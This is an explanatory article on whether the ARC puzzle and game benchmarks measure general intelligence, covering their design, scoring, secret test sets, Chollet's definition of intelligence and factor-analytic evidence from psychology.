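# Does the ARC benchmark measure general intelligence or a separate ability?

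## What is the ARC test, and what is disputed about it?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a family of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a Google researcher, released the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The original puzzles show a few small coloured grids, each paired with a changed version of itself. The test-taker must work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. People generally find these puzzles easy, but AI systems failed most of them until late 2024 and have improved rapidly since.

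ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains all three, tests commercial AI models on them and publishes the scores.

ARC is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. There is fairly little argument about the scores themselves, but more about what they measure. Chollet built the test to measure intelligence separately from memorised knowledge. If he succeeded, a rising ARC score shows progress in AI generally. If the test mostly rewards practice with coloured squares, a rising score is much less significant. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

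### One puzzle, worked through

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small example task. Every grid is two cells by two, and numbers stand for colours, with 0 as the background. In the first demonstration, the input has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the output is four 1s. In the second and third, the input has a 4 or a 6 in the bottom left corner, and the output is four 4s or four 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, and the test-taker has to supply the output.

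The natural rule is "fill the grid with the one colour that is there", so the answer is four 8s. But no demonstration contains an 8 or has its coloured cell on the right, so other rules fit them too. For example, "take the colour in the left-hand column and fill the grid with it" fits all three demonstrations but gives the wrong answer on the test. To get the task right, a solver has to prefer one rule to others that fit the same three examples.

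ARC gives no partial credit for a nearly correct grid. Under the success criterion in *ARC AGI 2*, the public repository of task files, the test-taker must choose the correct dimensions for the answer grid and fill in every cell correctly. Humans and machines get two attempts at each test input, and a system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. Some developers also track the share of correct cells, but that figure does not count toward the score.

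Real tasks are bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the test, describes a task with two demonstrations in which short red lines act as mirror axes and the solver has to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around them. Other tasks require counting, continuing a pattern, separating an object from its background, or several such steps in a row. The tasks contain no words and need no facts about the world. Their designers intend them to require only core knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, describes this as the notions of objects, number, space and goals that people have at birth or pick up very early with hardly any teaching.

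### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, the ten colours, the two attempts and the exact-match scoring, but changes the kinds of rules to be found. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* lists shapes that carry a meaning beyond their appearance, several rules that interact, and rules that apply differently depending on context. ARC Prize also removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry in the original 2020 competition had solved, because it judged that brute-force search could solve them. An average task takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. Scores are now reported with a cost because, in ARC Prize's view, a system that found answers by exhaustive search on unlimited hardware would not be showing intelligence.

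The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a different kind of test, made up of 135 turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt for the models opened with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and added only how to submit a move. So the player has to learn what the actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy one that teaches the basic mechanics.

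The scoring changes too. For each level that an AI completes, the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* give

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline. An AI that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and beating the humans earns at most 115%. Later levels weigh more: level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes double the actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 47%. No game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total is the average over all games.

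The baseline h is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level, so it excludes players who got stuck. At launch, h was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was changed because a baseline set by one very efficient run partly depended on luck. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of moves.

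The formula counts only moves in the game, so a model can compute for as long as it likes between them. "Action efficiency" therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs. The formula also changes what a percentage means. An AI that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of moves would score 25% on ARC-AGI-3, while 25% on ARC-AGI-2 means that three quarters of the puzzles went unsolved. For this reason, The Decoder, a technology news site, warned against comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores with those of the earlier versions.

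The harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory, can also greatly change an ARC-AGI-3 score. ARC Prize reports results under two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives that model's best score as 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

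### Why most of the tasks are secret

A test of new problems stops working once the problems are no longer new, so ARC Prize sorts its tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. Commercial models take the semi-private tasks, and since those models run on their makers' computers, the tasks have to leave ARC Prize's hands. It requires the companies to agree to retain no data, and concedes that some leakage is possible anyway. Only a few trusted parties ever see the private tasks, which decide the prize competitions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and the corresponding documents for the later versions give these sizes:

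| Version | Public, for training | Public, for evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | none | 25, as a demonstration | 55 | 55 |

A system's score can depend on which set of tasks it is tested on. When ARC Prize introduced the semi-private set in 2024, it re-ran older systems on it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* shows that icecuber, a winning program from 2020, scored 39% on public tasks but 17% on semi-private ones. Fitting to the public tasks is not the whole explanation, since ARC Prize acknowledges that the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are easier, and GPT-4o, which was not built for ARC, also fell, from 9% to 5%. An entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored about the same on both sets, at 42% and 43%. For ARC-AGI-3, it is less clear whether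 the public games are easier. ARC Prize called them easier than the hidden ones in its April 2026 paper, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

### Some terms, and a confusing name

Much of the evidence about ARC consists of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the scores move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

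People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, a general factor, accounts for much of this tendency. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

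<!-- Correction: the source marker in the sentence above is malformed. It should read: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. -->

The number of factors is not settled, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of only 29 models that found three factors. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor.

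Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already learned, as in a vocabulary quiz. ARC's designers wanted to measure fluid intelligence.

Chollet's puzzle benchmark shares the name ARC with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science questions that appears in many factor analyses of language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which finds a single general factor, lists an "ARC" beside MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Evaluators have often run those language and knowledge tests alongside the science test, so "ARC" probably means the science test there. If so, the result is not evidence about Chollet's puzzles.

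### Four answers

ARC Prize makes the most ambitious claim, that ARC measures the core of general intelligence. It calls ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". If that is right, people's ARC scores should correlate strongly with the general factor in human intelligence tests, and especially with fluid intelligence. A model whose ARC score rises sharply should also learn unfamiliar tasks of all sorts more quickly, including tasks without grids. And it should be very hard to build a system that does well on ARC but is useless at everything else.

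ARC Prize does not treat a top score as proof of general intelligence. It declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI (artificial general intelligence) after the model's result, pointing to the test's "tightly bounded scope and format". This is consistent with the slogan if a high score is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. That is a much weaker claim than the slogan suggests, because any AGI should also be able to pass many tests that don't measure general intelligence, such as a spelling test.

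Another view is that ARC measures something real that other benchmarks mostly miss. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, comes close to this view in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): other benchmarks test superhuman or specialist skills, while ARC exposes gaps that do not close merely from "scaling up". Vahdati and colleagues also hold that current evaluations mostly measure crystallised intelligence. On this view, ARC scores should correlate only weakly with other benchmarks across models, and two models with similar scores on other benchmarks could score very differently on ARC. In the extreme case, the scores would be orthogonal, or statistically independent. ARC scores would still have to correlate with something, such as scores on other tests of new problems, because a test full of random noise also correlates weakly with everything. Kamradt's claim is also narrower than independence,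 because a gap that scaling does not close may close in some other way, and ARC scores could then rise along with the rest.

ARC may also be one more indicator of a capability that all the benchmarks share. If so, ARC should load heavily on the general factor, and a model's other scores should predict its ARC score fairly well. Years of flat ARC scores would be consistent with this view, because the test could have been too hard to reveal differences between models, just as ten-year-olds of varying ability would all score near zero on a university mathematics exam.

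The most dismissive view is that ARC measures a narrow skill with grids. If so, systems built or trained for such puzzles can score well and do little else, and the gains from practice will not carry over to other work. Keeping the test tasks secret only partly prevents this, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation itself says it believes this has happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result was evidence of intelligence in o3 or of ARC's limits as a measure of it.

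*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes a milder position. It says that ARC appears to draw on visuospatial reasoning, a well-established human ability, but does not test reasoning in language. It adds that exactly which abilities ARC measures remains "empirically unclear".

The answer could differ between groups of test-takers and between versions of the test. A person who has never seen an ARC puzzle and a model that has trained on a million similar ones can produce the same grid in different ways, so a correlation found in people need not hold for models. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a challenge to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments, so evidence about the static puzzles is only partial evidence about the interactive games.

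## Why does Chollet hold that ARC measures intelligence and not skill?

The claim that ARC measures general intelligence rests on an argument in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers mostly judged systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet argued that such skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but very weak evidence in a machine.

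Chess is Chollet's main example. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because people do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, by searching through possible moves with the help of hand-coded chess knowledge. Neither the program nor what its builders had learned was much use outside similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, which is useful for many other things, whereas a machine can play as well using methods that have little other use.

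### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet says that developers can give a system skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying training data. For example, an engineer could work out the solution to an IQ puzzle and write it as a program. The program would then solve the puzzle, but the only intelligence involved would be the engineer's.

More data can also make a program more skilled. A program could store a table of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar one in the table and play the move stored there. For a video game, developers can generate as much play as they like, so they can fill the table until nearly every situation has a close match and the program plays very well. But its ability to cope with unfamiliar situations depends on how it judges similarity, which more data doesn't improve.

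Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI trained its system Five on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

This argument shows that a machine can be highly skilled without being intelligent, but not that any particular skilled machine lacks intelligence. ARC Prize no longer treats all deep learning as a lookup table, and *ARC-AGI-3* credits recent reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence". Even so, if a high score could come from either intelligence or a lookup table, we can't tell from the score alone which one produced it.

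Testing a system on many tasks doesn't solve the problem either, if the developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one. Chollet therefore wants a test to control for prior knowledge and experience, and to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. He calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation. The tasks must be new to the developers too because a program can solve an unfamiliar puzzle using rules that an engineer wrote after studying puzzles like it.

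### The definition in symbols

Leaving out some detail, Chollet's formula for efficiency in acquiring skills is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The scope is the range of tasks that the average covers. Chollet thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a scope, and that even human intelligence is rather specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He proposes using the tasks that matter to humans as the scope, since those are the only ones we can assess meaningfully. The value term expresses how much we care about each task.

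The other quantities use algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them can't be much shorter than the list of digits itself.

Suppose the shortest program that solves a task well enough is 100 bits long. If the system's initial state already contains enough relevant information to cut this to 80 bits, its priors for the task are 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. Experience is the information the system receives during training that is relevant to the solution and new to the system. Repeating a lesson therefore adds no experience for a fast learner that has already absorbed it, but adds more each time for a slow learner that still needs the repetition.

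Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond its training examples. Take the simplest program that handles all the training examples perfectly, together with the system as it was at the start, and ask what fraction of the full solution is still missing. If that simple program also works on the test, nothing is missing and the difficulty is zero. (Chollet's prose describes this quantity as the fraction that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, which is also what his argument needs.)

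In an invented example, two programs, A and B, learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80% of their games. Both start with priors of 0.2, and the game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 for each. We set the game's value to 1. A reaches that win rate after 20 games and has an experience of 0.3. B needs 2,000 games, because it keeps failing to learn from them, and has an experience of 1.3.

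- A scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8.
- B scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.3) ≈ 0.27.

A and B have the same win rate, but under the formula A is three times as intelligent as B, at least for this one game. A third program, C, also wins 80% of its games, but its developer wrote the winning strategy into it. Because C starts with the complete solution, its generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is its intelligence score.

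On Chollet's definition, a machine that arrives already knowing how to do almost everything may not be intelligent at all. Many people would find that odd, and whether to accept it is central to deciding whether ARC measures intelligence. Chollet quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's summary of about 70 definitions of intelligence, which describes it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, the same machine is extremely intelligent. Chollet says that his own definition isn't the "one true" one and is meant to be useful for research, so the claim that ARC measures intelligence is a claim about intelligence in his sense.

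### From the definition to the puzzles

ARC's design follows from this fairly directly. Any learner has to assume something about the world before it can learn from data, so a test without priors is impossible. Chollet's solution is to use only the priors that all humans share, and to list them. He takes the list from the theory of core knowledge, which has four parts:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact.
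- Some things are agents, which act to achieve goals.
- Small quantities can be compared, sorted, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

In the puzzles, this becomes tasks such as removing noise from a shape, extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle, or finding the most common object. Numbers stay below about ten. The puzzles exclude words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what those mean. Goals matter least because the grids are static, although people may still naturally see the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful action.

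ARC controls for experience by giving only a few demonstrations with each original task, 3.3 on average. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated tasks automatically. Each task is meant to be unique, so that solving one helps little with the next, and the test set is hidden so that developers can't prepare answers.

The list of priors is probably the weakest part of Chollet's argument. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* points out that several ARC tasks use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which Chollet's list doesn't mention, and that some use multiplication, which has to be derived from addition. People may not know these operations from infancy. If they don't, people who have studied programming and models trained on large amounts of code have an advantage that the test doesn't control for. Chollet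 himself wrote that it was unclear whether ARC captured innate human knowledge correctly.

### What the score leaves out

Researchers can't use the formula to calculate a real system's intelligence exactly, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a given output. They would have to approximate the quantities in the formula, and Chollet's paper doesn't do this for any ARC task. The exact lengths also depend somewhat on the programming language. This hardly matters for very long programs, but it can matter for ARC tasks because their solutions are often short.

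It is also unclear whether ARC tasks have much generalisation difficulty in Chollet's technical sense. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* says that solving an ARC task requires finding the simplest rule for the transformation. In the two-by-two puzzle described earlier, the correct rule, "fill the grid with the one colour that is there", is about as simple as a rule can be. If the shortest program that fits the demonstrations also solves the test, Chollet's formula gives a difficulty of zero. Chollet doubted that picking the simplest such program would work well on ARC. But he also listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty among the benchmark's weaknesses, so his paper doesn't settle the matter.

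More importantly, the score on the first two versions of ARC is just the percentage of tasks solved, and it isn't divided by priors or experience. In the card game example, that would be like going back to the table of win rates.

Chollet has a decent reply, which is that you don't need to divide by something that is the same for everyone. If all test-takers have similar priors and see the same three demonstrations, differences in their scores should mostly reflect how well they use that information. This seems reasonable for people who have never seen an ARC puzzle, but it is much less convincing for AI models, which have trained on different data in very different amounts. Chollet's own rule for such tests was that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test". Most of what a language model knows is irrelevant to coloured grids and wouldn't count under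 the formula, but knowledge of similar puzzles would, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of that a model has.

Hiding the test tasks only helps if they also differ from the public ones. If they don't, a model trained on generated lookalikes may have little to work out during the test. ARC Prize believes models were trained this way for the first two versions. Such a model resembles the lookup table, but it stores ways of solving puzzles instead of moves. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden tasks and has set up an academic panel to audit its testing. Those measures help against leaks and careless testing, but they don't stop models from training on puzzles similar to the hidden ones.

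For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. They also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is roughly similar to the use of program lengths in Chollet's formula, and it at least measures novelty numerically. But it only compares the games with each other, so it doesn't measure how much they differ from what a model saw in training.

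ARC Prize also tries to stop developers from raising their scores with a specialised harness. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. This demonstrates Chollet's original point, since the model was the same throughout and the extra skill came from the people who designed the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use.

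### Do cost and efficiency fill the gap?

ARC Prize also responds by reporting costs beside its scores, which helps show how much computation was behind a score. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing power. The improvement came from the additional computation rather than from greater knowledge.

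But Chollet's formula divides by information about the task, not by cost, and his 2019 paper treats computing efficiency as a separate quantity that researchers might want to add. A high price per task reveals brute-force search during the test, but not years of practice beforehand, because it leaves out the cost of training the model. Practice may even lower the price per task.

Comparing costs with humans is also difficult, because the result depends on how the human cost is measured. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. Human testers were paid about $12.78 per game before bonuses, while the energy their brains used per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra was about 27 times as expensive as the testers' pay and about 500,000 times as expensive as their brains' energy.

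ARC-AGI-3 counts a test-taker's actions, which brings its score closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would measure intelligence more directly, because the score could depend on how much feedback a test-taker needed before answering correctly. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't use that exact format, but its score now takes account of experience during the test. It still doesn't account for prior knowledge, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games could need very few moves.

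The Astra results also surprised the test's makers, who had expected before launch that AI systems would need many more moves than people even when they finished a game. Using the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, with 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize now says that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It takes this as a reason to keep counting actions, since the completion rate alone wouldn't have shown it. But if models usually either fail or play efficiently, the action count will add fairly little to the completion rate when comparing models.

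### What would solving ARC prove?

Chollet originally claimed that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI, by showing it a handful of examples, to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like fluid intelligence. His evidence was that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks.

This is close to the reasoning he rejected in the case of chess. In people, skill at chess also goes along with other abilities, but researchers could not infer from this that Deep Blue had those abilities. Chollet can answer that ARC, unlike chess, uses new tasks and controls for prior knowledge, but that answer depends on how well the controls work. He wrote that his claims are "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect", especially if unintelligent shortcuts turned up, and he himself made the comparison with the old hopes about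 chess. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, raises the question of whether he proposes ARC as an adequate measure and replies only that "ARC is a project in progress".

When o3 did well on ARC in December 2024, Chollet credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also proposed a new version of ARC and wrote, in a passage that *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* quotes, that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI". He therefore saw o3 as a real advance in the ability that ARC targets, but still short of general intelligence.

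ARC Prize took much the same position on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It declined to call the model AGI but described the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization". It had said at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't be proof of AGI, and now added that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October 2026, suggesting that people may look back on this model as the point when AGI arrived. The article sets the same ARC Prize caveats against his claim.

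ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No set of puzzles or games could by itself establish that a system meets this definition. The ARC series has the more modest stated aim of measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as a moving target. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and when AI catches up, it builds a harder benchmark. The next benchmarks may test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

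This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses in AI systems, but it complicates the claim that ARC measures intelligence. The low scores at each launch partly result from how the designers chose the tasks. It also makes the broader claim hard to refute, because a model that masters one version can always fail the next. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that Chollet's approach may define AGI so tightly around one class of abstraction puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence.

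In his 2019 paper, Chollet called for research that would help to decide whether ARC measures general intelligence. He wanted large studies of how well people's ARC scores predict their performance elsewhere and, once AI systems could solve ARC, research into whether their success carried over to useful work. He had neither at the time, and he listed the test's unproven validity among its weaknesses.

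## What would have to be true for ARC to measure a separate factor?

Psychologists mainly use the factor model to find out whether a test measures something that other tests miss. It also works for AI models, with some complications.

In its simplest form, the factor model splits a test-taker's score into three parts:

score = loading × general factor + specific ability + error

Each test-taker has one level of the general factor, which affects all their scores. Specific ability is whatever helps with only one test, such as a knack for coloured grids. Error is luck, such as a correct guess or an answer marked wrong because of a formatting slip. Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, trace the idea to Spearman, who held that the specific part of each task is unrelated to the general factor and to the specific parts of other tasks.

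Researchers who expect several shared factors give each factor its own loading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* writes this version as x = Lf + e, where x lists the scores, f lists the levels of the factors, L contains the loadings, and e is the part of the scores specific to individual tests.

Since the parts are independent, their variances (a measure of how widely scores spread) add. Suppose we rescale ARC scores to have a variance of 1, and ARC has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. The general factor then accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance. If error accounts for another 15%, specific ability accounts for the remaining 36%. If another benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and shares only the general factor with ARC, the two will correlate at 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. So ARC can correlate fairly highly with other benchmarks and still measure a good deal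 of specific ability.

### Three meanings of "separate"

People who call ARC separate from other benchmarks could mean different things. The strongest claim is that ARC scores are uncorrelated with theirs and have a loading of zero on the general factor.

The claim that ARC has substantial specific variance is much more modest. It is true of the invented ARC above, even though that test also depends heavily on the general factor, and it is true of many ordinary tests. Large specific variance also isn't enough to identify the ability behind it. The variance could come from reasoning about new problems, good perception of grids, or a lot of practice with similar puzzles.

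ARC Prize's references to fluid intelligence fit best with the claim that ARC measures a distinct factor. For this claim to be true, several tests, including ARC, have to correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. The factor they share can still correlate with the general factor, even very strongly.

### Fluid intelligence is distinct but not independent

Many psychologists arrange human abilities in a hierarchy, with at least 60 narrow abilities at the bottom, about ten broad ones (including fluid and crystallised intelligence) above them, and the general factor at the top. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, John Carroll proposed a three-layer model of this kind in 1993 after drawing together hundreds of data sets. In a meta-analysis of 60 articles, Bryan and Mayer (2020) found that the broad abilities correlate with one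 another at 0.52 to 0.66 on average, depending on how they estimated it.

Fluid intelligence is an extreme case, because it may not differ from the general factor at all. Kvist and Gustafsson analysed the scores of about 3,570 people in Sweden whose employment officers had suggested vocational training. They estimated four broad abilities from 17 tests, including number series, vocabulary and assembling mechanical models. Among people who had gone to school in Sweden, fluid intelligence had a loading of 0.98 on the general factor, compared with 0.80 for crystallised intelligence and 0.37 for visual perception. In two groups of immigrants, the loading of fluid intelligence was 0.99 and 0.98. It did not differ significantly from 1 in any of the three groups.

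Pooling the groups lowered the loading to 0.83. Many of the immigrants had had less chance to learn Swedish, which lowered their vocabulary and reading scores much more than their reasoning scores. The non-European group was 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group in crystallised intelligence but only 0.4 below it in fluid intelligence.

Kvist and Gustafsson had predicted this drop from the psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory, which says that people use fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge and other skills. Good reasoners therefore end up knowing more among people with similar opportunities, but the link weakens when opportunities differ. Kvist and Gustafsson concede that there is little other evidence for the theory.

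Not everyone finds such a close match. Gustafsson argued in 1984 that fluid intelligence and the general factor were the same thing, but Carroll reanalysed his data and didn't find a perfect relationship. Carroll did find in his wider survey that fluid intelligence had the highest loading of all the broad abilities. *Does Gf=g?* (2008) reports that fluid intelligence's loading on the general factor ranges from 0.89 to 0.96 across five age groups. In four of them, another broad ability, such as auditory processing or short-term memory, has a slightly higher loading. So there is fairly strong evidence that fluid intelligence is very close to the general factor, but weaker evidence that they are identical.

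If AI abilities were organised like human ones, a good test of fluid intelligence would correlate strongly with most other tests. It is therefore hard to argue both that ARC measures fluid intelligence in the human sense and that it is uncorrelated with other benchmarks.

There is a reasonable case, though, that AI abilities are organised differently from human ones. As Chollet argued, developers can supply a model with skills that people have to learn for themselves. Models also differ widely in their training data, much as the Swedish applicants did in their chances to learn Swedish. The fall from 0.98 to 0.83 suggests that such differences can weaken the link between reasoning and knowledge, but it would have to weaken much further to disappear.

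A single test of fluid intelligence can also have a lot of unique variance, however close fluid intelligence is to the general factor. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete a visual pattern, is the classic test of general intelligence. In one of Kvist and Gustafsson's models, it loads 0.65 on the general factor and 0.26 on a separate visual factor. The two factors account for about 42% and 7% of its variance, so about half is unique to the test. If researchers found the same for ARC, they wouldn't need a new kind of intelligence to explain the result.

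The answer also depends on which tests researchers compare ARC with. The psychologist John Horn rejected the general factor because he thought its nature changed with the choice of tests. Kvist and Gustafsson describe a study that gives this concern some support. Tests of crystallised intelligence had the highest loadings when the study included several of them, but not when it included only one. Similarly, a "general" factor from ten coding and mathematics benchmarks may largely reflect coding and mathematics ability. ARC could look separate from that factor without being separate from general ability more broadly.

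### Allowing for measurement error

Error makes two tests look less alike than the abilities behind them. Suppose ARC and another benchmark correlate at 0.68 across a group of models. Their reliabilities, meaning the share of each test's variance that isn't error, are 0.9 and 0.8. The correlation without error would be

0.68 / √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.80

Squaring the corrected correlation shows that the tests share about 64% of their reliable variance, which leaves about 36% for specific ability. Squaring the raw correlation of 0.68 instead gives 46%, which would make more than half of what ARC measures look separate. The correction is sensitive to the reliabilities. If both were 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.97, and almost nothing would be left for specific ability.

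Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by splitting it into halves and checking how well they agree. Including both halves in a factor model also lets them separate specific ability from error. Kvist and Gustafsson cite an earlier study that did this and found more unique variance in spatial and reasoning tests than in verbal ones. ARC requires both spatial perception and reasoning, so a large specific component would be fairly unsurprising.

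Many researchers analyse AI benchmarks with principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that this method has no separate term for error or anything else specific to one test. Principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, so quirks of a single benchmark can become part of what look like general abilities.

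### Why two versions of ARC are not enough

Suppose ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 still correlate at 0.72 after researchers remove everything the general factor explains. A second factor that both tests share would account for this if its two loadings multiply to 0.72. Many pairs of loadings do, such as 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.75 and 0.96, so this correlation alone isn't enough to determine the loadings.

A third test of the same ability solves this problem. If it correlates at 0.63 with ARC-AGI-1 and at 0.56 with ARC-AGI-2, the squared loading of ARC-AGI-1 is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The loadings of ARC-AGI-2 and the third test are 0.8 and 0.7. However, three loadings can usually be made to fit three correlations even if the model is wrong. Four tests give six correlations for only four loadings, so a wrong model is more likely to fit poorly.

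Adding more tests won't help much if they share the same format. A model that reads grids badly will do worse on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and a model that has practised on grid puzzles will do better on both. Either effect could produce a "factor" unrelated to reasoning about new problems.

Kvist and Gustafsson's measure of mental speed avoids this problem to some extent. It combines three tests in which people look for matching items in two columns, using digits in one test, letters in another and shapes in the third. Being used to working with digits would help someone on only one of them. To establish an ARC factor, researchers would likewise need tests of reasoning about new problems posed in words, code or something else instead of grids. ARC-AGI-3 helps a little because it consists of games, but it comes from the same designers and still uses a coloured grid.

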